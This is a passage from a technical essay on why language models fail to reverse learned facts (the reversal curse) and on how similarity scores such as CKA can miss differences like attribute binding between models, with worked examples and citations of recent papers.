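Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. When asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent and asked for the celebrity, it succeeded on only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know what the training text contained and kept only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction.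 GPT-4's later training may also have discouraged answers about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

### The missing term in the loss

Let $a$ be the name and $b$ the description, and treat each as a single token. Leaving out "is", the next-token loss on "A is B" is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(a) - \log p(b \mid a)$$

The model does have to predict the name, but only before the description appears. No term rewards it for predicting $a$ from $b$.

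Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Factorization Curse* that the same joint distribution can be written as either $p(a)\,p(b \mid a)$ or $p(b)\,p(a \mid b)$. The two products are equal, but a network computes $p(a \mid b)$ from a different input, and a loss based on the first product does not train that computation. They call it the factorisation curse when a model learns the joint distribution in one order of prediction and fails in another.

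The forward predictions still contain enough information to find the name. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(a \mid b) = \frac{p(a)\,p(b \mid a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(b \mid a')}$$

where the sum covers all candidate names $a'$. Suppose there are 30 equally likely names, and the model gives a description a probability of 0.5 after the right name and 0.001 after each of the others. Trying every name in turn would then identify the right one with a probability of about 95%. An ordinary prompt that begins with the description does not trigger this search, so the fact is in the weights but the model cannot reach it from that side.

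People often state a fact in both orders, so a model that made "B is A" more probable after learning "A is B" would predict later text better. Berglund and colleagues suggest that next-token training does not produce this behavior because each update is "myopic", improving the prediction of B from A regardless of whether the model will later need to predict A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified transformer that training on forward facts alone leaves the right reverse answer exactly as probable as every wrong one. This matches the finding that correct names were no more probable than random ones.

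### Training on other prediction orders

If the missing term causes the reversal curse, an objective that includes it should help. Kitouni and colleagues compared next-token training with training that masks text at random rates, the method behind masked diffusion models. Random masking trains the model to predict both names from descriptions and descriptions from names. The table gives accuracies as percentages.

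| Test | Next-token, forward | Next-token, backward | Random masking, forward | Random masking, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pairs of keys and values | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Names and birth dates of invented people | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Facts from Wikipedia passages | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

The main experiments used a different architecture for each objective, but Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results when they used the same architecture for all of them. Random masking removed the reversal failure on artificial pairs and greatly reduced it for invented people. On Wikipedia facts, it raised backward performance by less than four points and lowered forward performance by three, so the evidence from realistic text is much weaker.

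Models trained with a fixed masking rate of 15% scored only about 20% on the artificial pairs in both directions. Kitouni and colleagues attribute this partly to names that span several tokens, because a low fixed rate seldom masks the whole name, as with "New York" in BERT's training.

In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) changed the training task but not the model's architecture. They put each text in the prompt with some words hidden, and trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a next-token predictor, to write out the original. Its score on reverse questions about Berglund and colleagues' name-first facts rose from 0% to 95%, measured as the share of the correct answer's words that it produced. The model still read from left to right, so a model does not need attention to both sides to answer reverse questions.

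Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that masked training helped models answer reverse questions only when it hid the entity that the question asks for. On invented celebrities, BERT scored 86.4% on reverse questions, and a next-token predictor trained with Pan and colleagues' method scored 45.0%. Both scores fell to 0% when training hid other parts of each fact but never the entity asked for. This strongly supports the missing-term explanation, because the models still had masked training and BERT could still attend to both sides.

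The poem test that Nie and colleagues gave LLaDA is less decisive. Models had to supply the next or the previous line in 496 pairs from famous Chinese poems, without extra training. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.7% for next lines to 34.3% for previous lines, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 75.9% to 38.0%, while LLaDA's fell only from 48.8% to 42.4%. LLaDA was the best at recalling previous lines, but its gap was smaller mostly because it was worse at recalling next lines. The three models also learned from different text.

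*DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) finds that diffusion models also suffer from the reversal curse despite training in both directions.

### From one side of the blank to the other

The missing-term explanation also has a gap. Hiding "Alice" in "Alice's child is Bob" trains a masked model to predict "Alice" in a blank before "Bob". The reverse question, "Bob's parent is ...", puts the blank after "Bob". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training objective does not explain why learning the first should help with the second.

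Their answer comes from a transformer with a single attention layer. In this model, the score of a candidate word $A$ at blank position $i$ is

$$z_A = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, Y_{A,x_k}$$

Here $x_k$ is the word at position $k$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the attention from the blank to that position. $Y_{A,B}$ is a stored number that measures how strongly the word $B$ supports the answer $A$. With relative positional encodings, which encode the distance between words, position affects the attention but not $Y$. Training on "Alice's child is Bob" with "Alice" hidden increases $Y_{\text{Alice},\text{Bob}}$, and the model can use the same number to answer the reverse question. Training a next-token predictor on that sentence instead increases $Y_{\text{Bob},\text{Alice}}$, which does not help it find Alice from Bob.

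Jeon and colleagues prove that a small training step on the stored numbers for $B$ in the forward case also reduces the loss in the reverse case. The model must also pay enough attention to $B$ when given the reverse question. For RoPE, the relative position encoding used in most modern language models, they prove that forward and reverse attention scores are positively correlated on average. The proof assumes that the model's internal vectors vary in a particular pattern, and they acknowledge that nobody has established this for practical models. A positive correlation also does not guarantee enough attention to $B$, because the model divides its attention among other words too.

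The experiments are more persuasive about the role of architecture. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer masked models on strings of filler that contained one pair of letters, such as "d" and "D", always with the lower-case letter first. The models had to recover the lower-case letter from the capital. Only the positional encoding differed between these models:

| Encoding, strings of 10 characters | Forward | Reverse |
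|---|---|---|
| Absolute (each position has its own vector) | 98.3 | 11.5 |
| RoPE (rotates vectors according to position) | 99.3 | 43.1 |
| ALiBi (adjusts attention by a fixed amount per step) | 99.7 | 99.8 |

With the same objective and data, reverse accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 99.8% depending on the architecture, so masked training alone was not enough for good reversal in this setting. A one-layer next-token predictor scored 0% in reverse at every length tested.

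The letter task omits much of what makes reversal difficult in language. Each letter has one partner, which is always the right answer, but a language model must also know that the inverse of "child" is "parent" and that "Alice likes Bob" does not imply "Bob likes Alice". Jeon and colleagues leave open how models learn such inverses. They also fine-tuned LLaDA on family facts stated in one direction. The probability of the correct reverse answer rose but stayed below that of the forward answer. This result fits their account, but they did not vary LLaDA's positional encoding, so how much architecture contributes in large models remains unknown. In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model*, Xue, Xie and colleagues warn that architectural differences confound most comparisons between next-token and masked diffusion models.

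### Reversal as a rule about concepts

Next-token training does not make reversal impossible. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) found a setting in which ordinary next-token transformers learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. They gave every person and relation a single learned vector instead of a name made of tokens. The models saw facts about one group of people in both directions and facts about a second group in only one. On the missing directions for the second group, the models achieved a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975, where 1 means that the right answer always came first.

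The models had learned a general rule from the first group and applied it to the second, whose reversed facts were never training targets. When Wang and Sun gave each person a two-token name, with every token shared by ten people, accuracy on the missing directions fell to 0.0%. The first group had 50,000 people, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the reason.

They conjecture that the curse is a binding problem. Binding here means connecting a transformer's representation of a person it reads about with its representation of the same person as an answer, rather than pairing colours with objects as in CLIP. The first representation forms in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers, and nothing in the design makes them match. Shared name tokens add a difficulty, because an update about one person also alters the representations of people with similar names.

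To test this, Wang and Sun trained a model to predict the next concept's vector instead of the tokens of its name. The model learned to reverse facts, though less well when it had more layers or when more people shared a token. Adding a memory layer that in effect gave each name its own vector helped this model considerably, but did not help a model that predicted name tokens.

These repairs don't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of the objective, because predicting a vector with a contrastive loss is itself a new objective. They also require knowing in advance where the concepts are and that each name refers to one person. The experiment with one vector per person is better evidence, because the model still learned by predicting what comes next. It refutes the claim that next-token prediction rules out reversal, but real language models receive names as tokens, so the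 result may not apply to them.

### Reversed training text

Training on reversed text can also supply the missing predictions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train models on every text twice, once forward and once backward, while keeping chosen pieces such as names intact. They argue that even training on the whole internet would not remove the curse, because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a few items very common and most rare. A rare fact may therefore appear in only one order. Their models did far better on reversal tasks than standard models trained with the same amount of computation.

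Keeping names intact is important when reversing training text. Reversing every token turns "Daphne Barrington" into "Barrington Daphne", which teaches a model to write the name backward. In Kitouni and colleagues' test with artificial pairs, token reversal left backward accuracy at 0%, whereas entity reversal, which keeps the words within each name in order, solved the task. But when relations were not symmetric, entity reversal led to wrong inferences 44% of the time unless markers set off the reversed text.

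Results with pretrained models are less encouraging. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, entity-level reverse training raised Llama's score on reverse questions about name-first facts to only 12.5%, compared with 95% for masked fine-tuning. Paraphrasing worked better on Wikipedia articles, where ten paraphrases that kept the order of information raised Llama's backward score from 28% to 40%, and ten that changed the order raised it to 63%.

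### What the objective explains

The reversal curse meets both conditions for an objective-specific blind spot, at least on artificial facts. It can be predicted from the next-token loss, and it shrinks when researchers change the objective but keep the facts and the architecture. The failure also depends on the data, because the loss includes the reverse prediction whenever the text states the fact in reverse. Reordering the text adds that prediction without changing the loss formula, much as rearranging the batches made the floor-plan encoder learn left from right.

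A model's architecture determines whether it can use what it has learned in a new position or apply a rule of reversal to a new fact. The training objective alone does not seem to be enough for either. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that even models that answered reverse questions correctly seemed to store the two directions separately. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and the researchers found no consistent step from one to the other using linear probes. Some distance is expected, because they took the vectors when the model was about to produce different answers, and the probes could have missed a nonlinear connection. If the two directions are stored separately, masked training fixes the reversal curse by teaching each fact twice, and a model would still need training in both directions on each new fact.

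## What similarity scores can and cannot detect

Claims about convergence rest on similarity scores, but two models can have a high score without holding the same information. In the following made-up example, models A and B have a CKA of 0.95, and every input has the same nearest neighbour in both. Yet A can solve every swap pair, while B does no better than chance.

### Two codes for coloured shapes

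Each scene contains a square of colour $i$ and a triangle of a different colour $j$. Eight colours give $8 \times 7 = 56$ scenes, and the set includes the swap of every scene, such as a blue square with a red triangle for a red square with a blue triangle. Let $e_i$ be a vector of eight numbers with a 1 in the position for colour $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The models represent a scene as

$$B(i,j) = e_i + e_j, \qquad A(i,j) = \big(e_i + e_j,\;\; c\,(e_i - e_j)\big), \qquad c = 0.5$$

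Model B's eight numbers only record which colours are present. Model A has the same eight numbers plus eight more, which are positive for the square's colour and negative for the triangle's. To distinguish "red square, blue triangle" from its swap, a linear readout can subtract A's extra number for blue from its extra number for red. The result is 1 for the first scene and −1 for the second, so the readout is always right. B gives both scenes the same vector, so no readout of B can do better than 50%.

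To calculate linear CKA, let $S$ be the matrix whose 56 rows are the vectors $e_i + e_j$ after centring, and $D$ the matrix whose rows are $e_i - e_j$, which already average to zero. Each colour appears in 14 scenes and each pair of colours in 2. With $I$ for the identity matrix and $J$ for a matrix of ones, this gives

$$S^\top S = 12\,I - \tfrac{3}{2}J, \qquad D^\top D = 16\,I - 2J, \qquad S^\top D = 0$$

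The last product is zero because a scene and its swap have the same row in $S$ and opposite rows in $D$, so their contributions cancel. $S^\top S$ has the eigenvalue 12 seven times and 0 once, and $D^\top D$ has 16 seven times and 0 once. Their norms are therefore $12\sqrt7$ and $16\sqrt7$, and

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert S^\top S\rVert_F}{\sqrt{\lVert S^\top S\rVert_F^2 + c^4 \lVert D^\top D\rVert_F^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + c^4\,(8/6)^2}}$$

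At $c = 0.5$ this is $1/\sqrt{1 + 1/9}$, or about 0.95.

In B, the squared distance from a scene to its swap is 0, to any scene that shares one of its colours 2, and to the rest 4. In A, the squared distance to the swap is $8c^2 = 2$. It is $2 + 2c^2 = 2.5$ to scenes that keep one shape in the same colour, 3.5 to scenes in which a shared colour has moved to the other shape, and 5 to scenes with no shared colour. The swap is the nearest neighbour in both models, so the nearest-neighbour overlap at $k = 1$ is 100%, compared with 1 in 55 by chance. Measuring closeness by angle gives the same result, because all the vectors within a model have the same length.

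Varying $c$ changes the scores a great deal and A's accuracy not at all:

| $c$ | Share of A's variance that encodes binding | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap at $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.9999 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 0.997 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 43% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.18 | 0 |

A solves every swap pair in all five rows. The overlap drops from 1 to 0 at $c = 1/\sqrt3$, about 0.58, where the swap stops being the nearest scene in A. The overlap also depends on $k$. At $k = 25$, the neighbours are the swap and the 24 scenes that share a colour, and the overlap is still 1 at $c = 0.75$.

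This idealised example has no noise. In a real network, a binding signal as faint as the one in the first row would be hard to recover with a readout if there were random variation of a similar size. This is less of a problem at $c = 0.5$, where binding accounts for a quarter of A's variance.

Subtracting the vector of each scene's swap from the scene's own vector reveals B's failure. The two scenes contain the same colours, so the colours cancel and only the binding remains. In B all 28 differences are zero, whereas in A each has a length of $2c\sqrt2$, or 1.41.

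### Variance and usefulness

CKA is high in the example because it weights directions by the square of their variance. Each direction that encodes binding has a third of the variance of a direction that encodes colour, so it counts for a ninth as much. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the general rule. Take a dataset $X$, replace one of its principal components (the directions of greatest variation, in order) with random noise of the same variance, and call the result $\tilde X_k$. Then

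$$\text{CKA}(X, \tilde X_k) \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance of component $i$. If one component holds 50% of the variance and another 5%, wiping out the smaller one lowers CKA by at most 1%, however important it was.

Cloos and colleagues also showed that artificial data can score as highly similar to brain recordings even when task information is harder to decode from it. They adjusted random numbers step by step to make them more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains, and tested along the way whether a decoder could read the variables of the monkeys' task from the artificial data. In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either the colour or the motion. Even when the artificial data reached a CKA close to 1 with the recordings, a decoder was worse at telling which of the two the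 monkey was attending to than it was with the recordings. They also found no general threshold for a good score. For one set of recordings, the score at which most of the task information became decodable ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure.

Some measures, such as angular Procrustes similarity, do better than CKA. Angular Procrustes rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and turns the remaining mismatch into a score from 0 to 1. Cloos and colleagues found that it captured directions of low variance much earlier than CKA did, and that a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score but not the reverse. For models A and B, the Procrustes score is 0.67 at $c = 0.5$, well below the CKA score of 0.95. At $c = 0.1$, however, it is 0.93, so angular Procrustes only reduces the problem.

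*Representation biases* (2025) offers evidence from trained networks, whereas data optimised to raise a score show only what is possible. It describes a network that learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The network used both in the same way, for a yes-or-no classification from its last hidden layer, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. The network looked very similar to networks trained on only the easy feature and very different from those trained on only the hard one. The network trained on both features corresponds to model A, and the easy-only networks to model B.

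Something similar may be true of binding in real encoders. In CLIP's caption vectors, individual concepts account for up to 84% of the variance, which leaves little for encoding how those concepts are combined.

Low scores can also mislead. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) inserted a linear layer into a trained image network and trained the layer to make its output vectors as dissimilar as possible from its input vectors while keeping the network's answers correct. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. Separately trained networks of the same type averaged 0.92 in their stitching experiments. Similarly, in the worked example, versions of model A with $c = 0.5$ and $c = 2$ both solve every swap pair but have a CKA of only 0.49 with each other. Model A has a much higher CKA with the model that can't bind.

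Similarity is still relevant to what models can do. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), if two representations are similar in the strict sense of preserving the whole input alike, they are also similar for every task that can be derived from the input. A linear probe also does equally well on two sets of vectors whose linear CKA is exactly 1, because they differ only in ways that CKA ignores. But real scores are below 1, and how far below doesn't show which information is missing.

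### The choice of inputs

A score also depends on the inputs researchers choose. Suppose the test set keeps only one scene from each swap pair, the one in which the square's colour comes first in the alphabet. The CKA between A and B on the remaining 28 scenes is 0.97. More importantly, B now appears to encode binding, because a linear probe on its vectors names the square's colour correctly every time. B still has no information about which shape has which colour. The probe can succeed by giving more weight to colours that come earlier in the alphabet, so if B's vector lists blue and red, it picks blue.

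So no similarity score can detect a binding failure on a test set without swap pairs. Few ordinary photographs have an exact swap in the same collection, because most objects have typical colours. Adding a handful of swaps would not help much. If 10 images out of 1,000 belonged to swap pairs and two models agreed on none of those images' neighbours, the 10 images would lower the average overlap by at most 0.01.

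How far a similarity score from one set of images applies to another depends partly on the models' training objectives. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections, including flowers, aircraft and medical scans. It computed the CKA of every pair of models on each collection, then checked whether the pairs most alike on one collection were also most alike on another. The average correlation between collections was 0.76. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions. They were least consistent between image-text models such as CLIP and models trained to classify labelled images.

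The training data is another possible reason, because it varied with the objective. For instance, only image-text models were trained on the very largest datasets, and no image-text model was trained on ImageNet. Architecture seemed to matter little, and model size seemed to matter less than the objective.

Ciernik and colleagues also tested whether models with similar representations perform similarly. On collections from a single domain, such as flowers, pairs of models with higher CKA tended to differ less in accuracy. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had quite dissimilar representations. They conclude that whether the Platonic representation hypothesis holds depends on the dataset. Since the relation varies this much even among collections of ordinary photographs, it would be rash to assume that a score from any of them carries over to swap pairs.

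Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they use these scores to decide which network most resembles the brain. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) replaced the brain with a network of known design to test whether the scores would identify that design. CKA ranked the right design first, but some wrong designs scored nearly as high, and the margin depended heavily on the type of image shown.

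### Stimuli that expose a blind spot

A better set of inputs can be built around a change that a model can fail to represent with little increase in its training loss, such as a swap of attributes between objects in contrastive training. Each combination should appear as often as its swapped version, so that no other cue distinguishes the two. This is easy with rendered scenes but hard with photographs, because some combinations, such as blue bananas, are rarely photographed.

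The next step is to compare the differences within pairs instead of the vectors themselves. For pair $p$, let $d_p$ be the vector of one scene minus the vector of its swap. Researchers can compare the inner products $d_p \cdot d_q$ between the two models. Either scene in a pair can come first if the order is the same for both models, because reversing it changes the sign in both. Researchers should also report how long the differences are relative to the spread of all the vectors, because a normalised score could be perfect for two models whose differences are parallel but too small for any readout to use.

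A second baseline seems necessary, in addition to models that differ only in their random seeds. It consists of pairs of scenes that differ in some small way other than binding, for example with both shapes moved slightly. Comparing these pairs shows whether an encoder is insensitive to binding in particular or to small changes in general.

Other measures could help with parts of this. The decision variable correlation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) measures how closely two models agree, input by input, on how strongly they favour one answer in a chosen classification. It considers only the directions that matter for that classification, so variance in other directions has no effect, but the researcher has to know beforehand which task to examine. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) discusses measures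 that give each input its own score, for example by comparing its similarities to all other inputs in the two models. These could find inputs on which models disagree even if nobody had predicted the failure. A version based on nearest neighbours alone would still miss the difference between A and B, which agree on every scene at $k = 1$.

### Similarity and failure in the same models

The obvious experiment is to take matched models with different objectives, measure how similar they are, and test them for the blind spot expected from the objective. No published study seems to do all of this. Tschannen and colleagues have suitable models, a captioning encoder and a contrastive encoder trained on the same images. The remaining step is to measure how similar the two encoders are, on ordinary photographs and on swap pairs.

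Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) come closest to showing such a failure in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, 20 times with the usual loss and 20 times with an extra term that pulled its neurons into groups, each specialised in one digit. Accuracy was about 98.5% with either loss. The CKA similarity score was 0.976 among the ordinary networks, and also 0.976 between the ordinary networks and those trained with the extra term. But the two kinds of network were organised differently inside, and the ordinary ones recognised 31.8% of heavily blurred digits, compared with 28.2% for the others.

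Here a change of objective altered behaviour without changing the similarity score, but the example is modest. The gap is under four points, and nobody had predicted from the extra term that it would make networks worse at blurred digits. Much of what the extra term changed is also how information is distributed over individual neurons, which CKA disregards by design. A linear readout could often compensate for that change, but no readout can give model B the binding it lacks.

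Bertram and colleagues also found that in recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, CKA between a random 5% of the neurons and the whole population stays near its maximum. The score therefore depends little on what most individual neurons do.

*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) tested binding in 26 image encoders with different objectives, using artificial scenes. It found no significant correlation between binding accuracy and standard measures of how an encoder's vectors are arranged. One version of DINOv2 scored 74.6% at detecting whether two arrangements differed but only 30.2% at picking the arrangement that matched a query. However, the measures of vector arrangement appear to describe each encoder by itself, not how similar two encoders are, and the encoders differ in more than their objectives.

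The result of the missing experiment is hard to guess. Linear probes recover binding from CLIP's image vectors for simple scenes, so the two vectors in a swap pair differ for those scenes. If the captioning encoder's vectors differed in a similar way, a high similarity score for the two image encoders would be correct, and the twenty-point gap in accuracy would come from the readout.

### The dispute over calibrated scores

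The argument that similarity scores fail to detect blind spots also depends on the scores being high, and in 2026 researchers disagreed about how much models' representations converge.

Gröger and colleagues identified two ways larger models can score higher without being more alike. With $n$ inputs and vectors of length $d$, the CKA between unrelated representations grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, so wider models have a higher baseline. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely. Width does not raise the baseline for neighbour overlap, because its chance level depends only on $k$ and $n$.

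To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recorded the highest score over all layers each time. Let $\tau$ be the threshold that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score $s$ then becomes

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

Before the correction, CKA between vision and language models correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. After the correction, that correlation fell to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues present this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. Models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but there is little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry.

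In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a pair of larger models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The raw score rises, but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.14. This can happen because the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the two models are most alike.

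Shi and colleagues measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, in four families of models:

| Family | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The table alone does not prove their case. If a larger pair of models can reach 0.30 by chance, a score of 0.40 is weaker evidence of similarity, and the correction is right to reduce it. Their better argument is that when the layers were fixed in advance, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families, at both the middle layer and the last layer. This test used the same preprocessing as the original work on the Platonic hypothesis. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

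That seems a fair conclusion, but their results also show that all these trends are fragile. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for statistical significance. For BLOOMZ at the middle layer, a simpler way of normalising the vectors changed the trend from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So the trend in neighbour overlap remains after calibration but can reverse with different preprocessing.

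Similarity scores also depend on the number of inputs. When Shi and colleagues increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. With more images, the 10 nearest are closer to the input, so matching them requires finer distinctions. But the overlap expected by chance fell even faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times.

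*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models converge on relations between inputs at every scale and much less on distances, so the contrast between local and global agreement is the wrong one. The paper compares minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs by the shortest possible set of links. Larger models' trees had more links in common, even after calibration, but the trend weakened when the links also had to match in length. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little evidence of global agreement.

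In an idealised model with unlimited data, two learners trained with different contrastive losses rank all distances in the same order, but the distances themselves differ. Their neighbours are therefore identical, while their CKA is below 1. In trained image networks, however, none of 64 pairs trained on the two losses with 500,000 images agreed on neighbours to the required tolerance.

The evidence for convergence is therefore strongest for neighbours, and models A and B share all their neighbours at $k = 1$. Even if the hypothesis is entirely right about neighbours, one model could still bind while another does not.

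### The case for convergence

Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis have a good reply to examples like this one. The hypothesis is about where models are heading as they become more capable, and a model that guesses on swap pairs can still improve. It also covers only the information that the models' inputs share. If the captions rarely make clear which object has which colour, an encoder trained on them can't be expected to agree on binding with one that had better evidence. The contrastive loss partly supports this reply, because the best possible scorer under that loss does separate swaps.

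Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalize this reasoning in *Contravariance Theory*. They argue that hard tasks have fewer solutions than easy ones, so networks that solve a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. They prove that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task without superfluous parts, and a linear map relates their representations at two successive layers, then their individual neurons must also match, apart from order and scale. They also prove that a linear match at the final layer implies a linear match at the earlier layers. For such networks, the choice of similarity score would hardly matter.

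The theorems apply only to what the task requires, though. If the task is to name the colours in a scene, B is a minimal solution. A also solves it, but the theorems don't cover A because it has extra numbers that the task doesn't need. If the task includes swap pairs, B fails, so it is no longer one of the solutions being compared. Ordinary contrastive training lies in between, since it rewards binding only slightly. It is an empirical question how strongly that pushes real networks to converge.

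The pressure may be weak, since larger CLIP models and more training data improved accuracy on swapped attributes far less than on replaced objects. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that still larger models will succeed on swapped attributes. That may be true, but without a measurement, the same answer could excuse any failure. Researchers could track the differences in representation within swap pairs as contrastive and captioning models grow. The hypothesis predicts that these differences will become more alike across the two kinds of model, even though they contribute little to the usual similarity scores.
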